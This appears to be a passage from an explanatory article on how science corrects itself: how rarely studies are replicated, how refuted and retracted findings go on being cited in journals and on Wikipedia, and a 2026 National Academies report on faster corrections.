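Outside the large projects, scientists rarely publish a study whose main purpose is to repeat an earlier one. *The prevalence of replications in psychology* looked at 84,834 empirical articles published from 2010 to 2021 in psychology's 100 highest-impact journals and found 169 direct replications, or 0.2 per cent. At that rate, at most about one article in 500 would ever be directly replicated. Other fields may be no better. *How Transparent and Reproducible Are Studies That Use Animal Models* found no replications among 255 studies of opioid addiction in animals.

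A broader definition of replication gives a much higher figure. *Estimating the Prevalence of Replication Research Is Challenging* found that nearly 20 per cent of 1,224 psychology articles from before 2012 described repeating earlier methods or re-examining earlier findings, often as part of a study with another purpose. Searching a database for the word "replication" and its variants would have missed more than four-fifths of these articles. The 0.2 per cent figure is therefore the better estimate of how often scientists set out to check a published study, but the 20 per cent figure suggests that they do more checking during other research than such searches reveal.

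### What the projects leave out

SCORE covered only positive claims in quantitative social science. Apart from cancer biology, most of natural science has had no comparable audit. *Epidemiological characteristics and prevalence rates of research reproducibility across disciplines* collected repeat studies and reanalyses published in 2018 and 2019, and found success rates of 86 per cent in the health sciences and 29 per cent in psychology. But those studies were not a random sample, and the psychology figure rises to 51 per cent if one document that reported its outcomes unclearly is excluded.

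Natural scientists test one another's important claims, though not always soon. When the geochemist Clair Patterson announced in 1953 that the earth was 4.5 billion years old, far older than earlier estimates, able critics immediately tried to prove him wrong and failed. Archaeologists dated a camp at Monte Verde in Chile, discovered in 1976, to about 14,500 years ago, which made it a landmark in the history of the Americas, but according to Zimmer, almost 50 years passed before an independent team repeated the work. In March 2026 the team concluded that people had lived there between 4,200 and 8,200 years ago. The original researchers dispute this.

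Replication projects also test individual findings, and a false theory can rest on findings that replicate. Geologists who believed the continents were fixed were right about most of the rocks and fossils they described, so a team that repeated their fieldwork in 1926 would have reported a high success rate.

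## What happens to findings after they are refuted or retracted

When a large trial or replication contradicts a claim, scientists may drop the claim, defend it, or never hear of the new evidence. Researchers can study these reactions by counting later papers that cite the original study and reading them to see whether their authors still believe the claim.

### Vitamin E and the heart

In 1993 two large American studies of nurses and other health workers reported that people who took vitamin E supplements had less heart disease. The participants had chosen for themselves whether to take the supplements. The HOPE trial, published in 2000, randomly assigned more than 9,500 people at high risk of heart disease to take vitamin E or a placebo, and found that the vitamin made no detectable difference. Over about four and a half years, 16.2 per cent of the vitamin group had a heart attack or stroke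 or died of heart disease, compared with 15.5 per cent of the placebo group.

Athina Tatsioni, Nikolaos Bonitsis and John Ioannidis (2007), in *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature*, sampled articles that cited the 1993 studies before and after the trial, and rated each one as favourable, unfavourable or neutral towards vitamin E. They did the same for articles citing two other medical claims that trials had contradicted:

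| Claim | Published | Contradicted | Citing articles still favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin E prevents heart disease | 1993 | 2000 | 50% in 2005 |
| Beta-carotene prevents cancer | 1981 | 1994–96 | 62.5% in 2006 |
| Oestrogen prevents Alzheimer's disease | 1996 | 2004 | 61.7% in 2006 |

Supporters of vitamin E and oestrogen argued, for example, that the trials had tested different people or different treatments from the original studies. This was a fair point about HOPE, which tested people already at high risk and so left open whether vitamin E helps healthy people. The articles that favoured beta-carotene are harder to excuse, because they did not discuss the contrary trials. In one of those trials, Finnish smokers who took beta-carotene got more lung cancer than those who did not.

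Authors who cited the HOPE trial along with the 1993 studies were much less likely to favour vitamin E. Perhaps the trial persuaded most people who read it, or perhaps authors who still believed in vitamin E preferred not to mention it. The beta-carotene citations all came from specialist journals, whose authors may not have followed the clinical trials.

These percentages can make a field look more stubborn than it is. Suppose 100 authors a year cite a claim, all favourably, until a trial refutes it. Afterwards 80 stop believing and citing it, 10 cite it to criticise it, and 10 still believe it and cite it favourably. Half of the citations are now favourable, although 90 of the 100 authors have changed their minds. Researchers therefore also need to know whether the total number of citations fell.

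### Citations after a failed replication

In *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, Paul von Hippel (2022) counted citations to 98 of the psychology papers from 2008 that the Open Science Collaboration tried to replicate. Most papers are cited less as they age, so he compared the change in citations for papers that failed to replicate with the change for those that succeeded. By this comparison, a failed replication reduced a paper's citations by 5 to 9 per cent, a drop that was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

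Fewer than 3 per cent of the articles that cited an original study also cited the replication. Most authors therefore had either not heard of the result or not thought it worth mentioning. It is plausible that they had not heard of it, because the collaboration published all its results in one article with a general title. Felix Schafmeister (2021) studied 95 replications from the same project in *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* and also found little change in citations.

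One defence of the citing authors is that a single failed replication does not refute a claim. Tom Hardwicke and colleagues (2021) therefore chose four much stronger cases for *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*. In each, many laboratories had jointly repeated an experiment and contradicted a well-known finding. One such finding was that cartoons seem funnier to people holding a pen between their teeth, which pushes the face into a smile.

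Even after the failed replication, favourable citations of the original study fell only slightly and unfavourable ones rose only slightly. Most articles that cited the original did not cite the replication. Of those that cited both and still favoured the original, only about half explained why. Hardwicke's group accepted that scientists may reasonably still believe a finding after a failed replication, but thought they should at least mention the failure and respond to it.

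In *Nonreplicable Publications Are Cited More Than Replicable Ones* (2021), Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy combined the psychology project with two others, one that repeated economics experiments and one that repeated social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. Papers that failed to replicate had on average about 150 more citations than those that succeeded, and the gap did not narrow after the failures became public. Only 12 per cent of the later citations acknowledged the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers apply lower standards to interesting results, which also attract citations.

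The size of the citation gap is uncertain, because a few famous papers can dominate an average. If nine papers have 100 citations each and a tenth has 1,600, the average is 250, more than twice what most of them received. Yang, Youyou and Uzzi (2020), in *Estimating the Deep Replicability of Scientific Findings Using Human and Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that papers that fail to replicate spread through the literature as quickly as those that succeed. This claim is weaker than Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's, but it still counts against the idea that scientists filter out false findings by ignoring them. In SCORE, people could often tell which claims would replicate, but their private doubts seem to have little effect on what they cite.

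### Ego depletion

Ego depletion, another of Hardwicke's four cases, is the theory that self-control draws on a limited supply of mental energy, so that resisting one temptation leaves less for the next. In 1998 Roy Baumeister and three colleagues put 67 hungry students in a room that smelled of freshly baked chocolate cookies. They told some to eat only radishes, let others eat the chocolate, and offered a third group no food. All three groups then worked on an unsolvable puzzle. The radish eaters gave up after about 8 minutes, compared with 19 minutes for the chocolate eaters and 21 for those who had no food.

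Other psychologists found similar effects with many other tasks. In 2010 a review combined 198 tests and calculated an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations. At that size, the average person whose self-control had been used up would do worse than 73 per cent of people who were fresh. But the review relied mostly on published studies, and in 2014 Evan Carter and Michael McCullough argued that the effect might be close to zero after correcting for publication bias.

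In 2016 Martin Hagger and colleagues published the results of a test run in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants. Participants first did a tedious computer task in which they pressed a key for some words containing the letter *e* and held back for others. The effect on their later self-control was 0.04 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. The result was compatible with no effect and ruled out an effect near 0.62.

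Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs replied that the task had not depleted anyone. In the older version, people first got used to crossing out every *e* and then had to override the habit, but the new version left out the first stage. Researchers could test this objection, and Vohs helped to do so by leading a second project, published in 2021. In it, 36 laboratories used two procedures meant to be better tests of the theory. With 3,531 participants, the effect was 0.06 and not significant. It rose to 0.08 and became significant when the researchers included people they had planned to exclude. In the same year, a team led by Junhua Dang reported a significant effect of 0.10 from 12 other laboratories.

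If the effect exists in such experiments, it is about a sixth of the size psychologists believed in 2010. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.62, researchers need about 41 people in each of two groups, but for an effect of 0.10 they need about 1,570. The original experiment had 67 people in three groups, so it could hardly have detected an effect as small as the one the large projects found.

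Researchers still disagree about what to conclude. Michael Inzlicht, who had published many studies of ego depletion, said publicly in 2016 that he had come to doubt it. Baumeister and three co-authors wrote in a 2024 review that researchers had firmly established that the effect replicates, and recommended that experiments use longer and more tiring tasks. They may be right that an hour of hard mental work tires people more than a few minutes of looking for the letter *e*. But the theory became famous for a broader claim, that a small act of restraint makes a large difference to self-control soon afterwards.

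Ten years after the first large test, some specialists have given up the theory of ego depletion, others have revised it, and many authors in neighbouring subjects cite the old experiments without mentioning either response. Because of the large tests, psychologists who want to defend the theory today can no longer rely on small positive studies and have to argue about effect sizes of 0.1 and stronger tasks.

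### What citation counts miss

Researchers can keep citing a claim long after the people best able to judge it have dropped it. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues studied 847 New Zealanders and reported that stressful events were more likely to lead to depression in people with a short version of the serotonin-transporter gene. Hundreds of studies of this gene followed. Laramie Duncan and Matthew Keller (2011) reviewed the first decade of psychiatric research on how single genes interact with the environment and found that 96 per cent of new claims were positive, but only 27 per cent of replication attempts were.

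Many psychiatric geneticists then began searching the whole genome in very large samples. In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues tested 18 popular candidate genes for depression, including this one, in samples of up to 443,264 people. As a group, the candidates were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes. A citation count would combine psychologists who still relied on the gene with geneticists who mentioned it as a warning, and would omit geneticists who no longer thought about it.

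A claim can also fade without anyone correcting it. Citations of most papers, including correct ones, fall within a decade or two. Some true findings become so familiar that people stop citing the source, as when biologists mention the double helix without citing Watson and Crick. A falling count therefore doesn't show whether scientists have rejected a claim, accepted it or lost interest in it. If they forget a false claim without recording what was wrong with it, someone may propose it again twenty years later.

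Many citations of refuted findings do no harm. An author may cite a refuted experiment for its questionnaire, or add it to a list of ten studies that all make the same point. Reading the citations, as Hardwicke and Tatsioni did, helps to separate these uses, but even a favourable citation does not show that the citing author's conclusions depended on the refuted finding.

### How a paper comes to be retracted

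Scientists who cite a failed replication have to judge for themselves how much it matters. A retraction is supposed to be clearer, because the journal tells readers not to rely on the paper. Journals seldom retract a paper merely because other scientists could not replicate it. They usually want evidence of a serious mistake, unreliable data or misconduct. According to a study listed by Retraction Watch, a website that tracks retractions, misconduct accounts for more than half of retractions in psychiatry and psychology.

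A journal's investigation of a paper typically begins with a complaint from a reader, a co-author or a volunteer who looks for suspicious data. The editor asks the authors to explain, and may ask for the raw data or refer the matter to their university. During the investigation, the journal can publish an "expression of concern" to warn readers. If the problem turns out to be serious but limited, the journal can publish a correction. If it retracts the paper, it normally leaves the text online with a notice attached.

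The evidence against a paper can be quite different from a failed experiment. Retraction Watch's *Journal’s investigation into paper finds modern text in images* (2026) describes a 2019 paper in the *American Economic Review* about a work programme in Italy after the Second World War. A typeface expert found modern lettering in images supposedly from the mid-twentieth century, and the journal retracted the paper about seven years after publishing it.

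Journals may also fail to help authors who want to correct their own papers. The neuroscientist Marc Tessier-Lavigne, who later became president of Stanford University, approached two journals about problems in his papers. Scientific American's *Science Corrects Itself, Right?* recounts that *Cell* decided a correction was unnecessary, while *Science* agreed to publish his corrections but did not. Stanford's investigators still blamed him for not pursuing the matter. Both journals retracted the papers in 2023, more than 20 years after publishing them.

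### How long retraction takes

By August 2026 the Retraction Watch database held more than 66,000 retractions. A retraction typically comes about 2.4 years after publication, based on the database's figures, according to the journalist 文 (2026), who relays a report in *Nature* in *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误*.

This figure counts from publication, so it doesn't measure how quickly journals respond to complaints. A journal may retract a ten-year-old paper within a month of the first complaint. Nobody has general figures for the delay between complaint and retraction, because journals seldom disclose when they first heard of a problem.

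A refuted paper can stay in the literature for years before it is retracted. In September 2021, *Scientific Reports* published a paper claiming that an exploding asteroid had destroyed Tall el-Hammam, an ancient city near the Dead Sea, about 3,600 years ago, and might have inspired the story of Sodom. According to Hayadan's *האקדמיות בארה"ב* (2026), the journal published an article pointing out errors in the analysis in 2022 but did not retract the original until April 2025, about three years later.

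Retraction may have become faster, but this is hard to establish. Palmer, in *Retractions Occurring More Quickly*, reported that the average time from publication to retraction had fallen from about 50 months before 2002 to about 24 months afterwards. However, the newer papers had had less time to be retracted. A 2010 paper that would be retracted after ten years could not be counted in 2013, and leaving out such cases makes the average for recent papers too short. *Killing the 'zombie papers'*, in NZ Doctor, reports that retraction is faster in Western Europe and North America than in South America or Asia, and attributes the difference to higher standards of good practice.

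Most papers that deserve retraction probably never get it. Mother Jones' *Why Are So Many Studies Being Retracted?* gives an older estimate from the Retraction Watch team that one paper in 50 ought to be retracted, when journals were retracting fewer than one in 1,000. If so, at least 95 per cent of the papers that should have been retracted had not been. The estimate is rough because it drew on surveys in which about 2 per cent of scientists admitted having fabricated or altered data at least once. Those scientists may also have written many honest papers, and others may have lied in their answers. Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, told The Scientist in 2026 that the rising number of retractions is a good thing because it means somebody is cleaning up the record. The rise may also mean that there is more misconduct to find.

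### Citations after retraction

A retraction does not stop people citing a paper. In *Continued Use of Retracted Papers*, Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider (2021) examined 13,252 passages in which biomedical articles cited papers that had already been retracted. Only 5.4 per cent acknowledged the retraction. Some of the citing authors had presumably finished writing before the retraction appeared, but that explains only citations made in the first year or two, and Hsiao and Schneider found that acknowledgements remained rare long afterwards.

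Scientists can easily miss a retraction. They may have saved a copy of the paper years earlier, or copied the reference from another article without opening the paper itself. So the low figure is better evidence that warnings fail to reach scientists than that they knowingly rely on bad work.

Retracted papers do the most harm when later calculations use their data. Chang Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Trial Retractions on the Healthcare Evidence Ecosystem*, found 847 medical reviews that had combined the results of retracted trials with those of other trials. Removing the retracted trials from 3,902 of the reviews' calculations changed whether the result was statistically significant in 16 per cent of cases and reversed the direction of the estimated effect in 8.4 per cent. Reviews with conclusions distorted by the retracted trials were cited in 157 clinical guidelines.

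Most of the calculations therefore survived, as expected when a retracted trial was only one of many. But doctors consult guidelines because they have no time to check every trial, and they cannot tell which recommendations belong to the affected minority. The thousands of citations of the retracted amyloid paper in articles about Alzheimer's disease may have done little damage by comparison, since the main drugs did not depend on that paper.

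### Retracted papers on Wikipedia

Most people who are not scientists learn about research through intermediaries such as Wikipedia, where anyone can correct a page in minutes. In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2026, first posted in September 2025), Shi, Yu and colleagues measured how long editors take to deal with citations of retracted papers. They found 1,181 such citations in the English edition and searched more than 800,000 past versions of the pages to see when editors had added and dealt with each one.

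Editors had mentioned the retraction from the start in 28 per cent of the citations. Another 51 per cent dated from before the retraction. In the remaining 20 per cent, editors had cited a paper that was already retracted and given no warning in the text.

Shi and colleagues counted a citation as corrected if editors removed it or added a warning to the text of the article. They started the clock on the date of the retraction, or on the date when the citation appeared if that was later. Many citations were still uncorrected when the study ended in October 2024, and leaving these out would have made Wikipedia look too fast. The researchers therefore used survival analysis, a method doctors use to estimate how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a study. The median time to correction was 1,344 days, or nearly four years, with large differences between fields:

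| Field | Citations | Median days to correction |
|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences | 100 | 228 |
| Social sciences | 60 | 724 |
| Health sciences | 324 | 1,846 |
| Life sciences | 278 | 2,720 |

Citations in the health sciences lasted eight times as long as those in the physical sciences, although Shi and colleagues had suggested that public interest in medicine might speed up corrections there. Editors were quicker to correct citations of papers that were free to read or often mentioned on Twitter. They were slower when a paper had many academic citations, possibly because they hesitate to delete a source that seems authoritative. If so, a false finding that influenced many scientists will also last longer among the public.

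A program called RetractionBot also adds warnings to Wikipedia's reference lists, and it had flagged 59 per cent of the citations in the analysis at some point. Shi and colleagues did not count these flags as corrections because most readers never look at the references, but a reader who did would often have found a warning much earlier than the medians suggest. The flags also seemed to help, since editors corrected citations at a higher rate after they were flagged. On the other hand, the study counted every lasting removal as a correction, including any made by an editor who was rewriting the page and didn't know about the retraction.

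Wikipedia citations of retracted papers can remain uncorrected long after the retraction is public, even though the hardest work, finding the fault and investigating it, is already done. Half of the citations were to papers that had taken more than five years to be retracted.

### The National Academies report

On 24 November 2026 the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, published *Maintaining the Reliability of the Scientific Record*, a report on how to speed up the correction of published research. The committee that wrote it, chaired by the cell biologist Randy Schekman, concluded that journals correct and retract papers too slowly and inconsistently. According to the National Academies' *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026), the report's release was delayed by five days because some of its references gave authors the wrong first names.

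The committee recommended that editors usually finish reviewing a complaint about a single paper within 12 weeks, and almost always within six months. The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose existing guidelines many journals follow, asks only for a prompt response. Journals should also look for problems themselves instead of waiting for complaints, for example by monitoring websites where scientists criticise published papers.

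Editors often delay acting on a paper until a university decides whether anyone committed misconduct, which requires it to establish who did what and whether they meant to. Readers mainly need to know whether they can trust the paper, and an editor may be able to settle that in weeks by examining the data. The summary in the National Academies' *Corrections and Retractions* therefore recommends that journals review the paper separately, share information with the university, and publish a temporary notice in the meantime. It also recommends that they link each retraction notice to the paper and publish the details in machine-readable form, so that reference software and programs like RetractionBot can warn people automatically.

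The committee also wants to remove the stigma that discourages authors from correcting their own papers. Dorothy Bishop, a psychologist on the committee, said that authors should not have to associate retraction with misconduct. *Science* and the Committee on Publication Ethics had already said much the same, without obvious effect. As long as misconduct causes so many retractions, readers who suspect it will often be right. The separate label that Rohrer and colleagues proposed might therefore reduce the stigma more than another appeal would.

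The research ethicist C. K. Gunsalus told *Nature* that the deadlines and the call for active checking were sensible and useful, but that other parts of the report restated norms that are hard to enforce. The deadlines will also be hard to enforce unless journals follow the recommendation to disclose when they first learned of a problem. Anyone could then use that date and the retraction date to calculate how long each journal takes to retract a paper, and authors could compare journals before deciding where to publish.
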